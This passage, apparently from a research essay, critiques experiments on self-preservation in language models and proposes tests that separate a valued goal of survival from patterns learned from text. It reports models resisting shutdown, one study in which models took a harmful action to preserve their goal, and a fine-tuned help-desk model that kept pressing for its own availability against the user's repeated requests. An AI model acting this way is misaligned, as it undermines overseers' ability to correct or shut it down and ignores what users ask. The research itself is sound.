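Other experiments on self-preservation have similar problems. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) made models choose between two strategies and asked them for both the thoughts they would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody would see. A judge then looked for self-preservation in the final decisions. Asking for secret thoughts strongly encourages a story about a secret motive. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and that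 prompts with tighter constraints reduced it in most. It attributes this language to the amount of human writing about survival. That explanation is plausible, but people also say more about their fears when invited to talk at length, so sensitivity to the prompt doesn't prove that the language reflects no real concern for survival.

A model might also protect itself in order to achieve another goal, since an assistant can't finish its report if someone switches it off. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing studies can't yet distinguish this explanation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario. In one study of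 16 models, for example, a harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they had been given.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change the words and the stakes independently.

| Change to the test | Survival valued for itself | Survival valued for the task | Pattern learned from text |
|---|---|---|---|
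| Same danger, described in neutral words | still avoids it | avoids it if it threatens the task | avoids it less |
| Frightening words, no danger | carries on | carries on | acts as if in danger |
| Shutdown that helps the task | resists | accepts | depends on the wording |

The neutral description might replace "energy" with "counter" and "die" with "leave the list". In preliminary trials, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" and saw similar behaviour, but the rest of the prompt still included the statement that agents without energy would die. The experimenter should also check that the model understands the neutral version, since a model that doesn't recognise the danger will ignore it regardless of what it values.

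Researchers can also change the training text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to imitate answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. A comparison set of answers also recommended keeping the model running, but for practical reasons and without giving it a personal stake. In 36 test scenarios judged by another model, the models trained on answers with a personal stake showed the strongest self-preservation. One of these models, acting as a university help-desk assistant, kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note.

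Text can produce this behaviour without any reward for surviving. That explains where the behaviour came from, but a disposition learned from text could still work as a valuation, just as people who learn from stories to fear wolves are really afraid. Butlin, however, would probably deny that a model trained only by imitation has acquired a goal.

A direct test would be to find an internal state that tracks the agent's energy and change it, as researchers did with the internal board representation of a model trained on Othello moves. If lowering the state's value made the agent cautious across many tasks, however the prompt described them, the state would be working as a valuation of survival. If it only made the agent write more about hunger and death, the agent would more likely be reproducing patterns from its training text.
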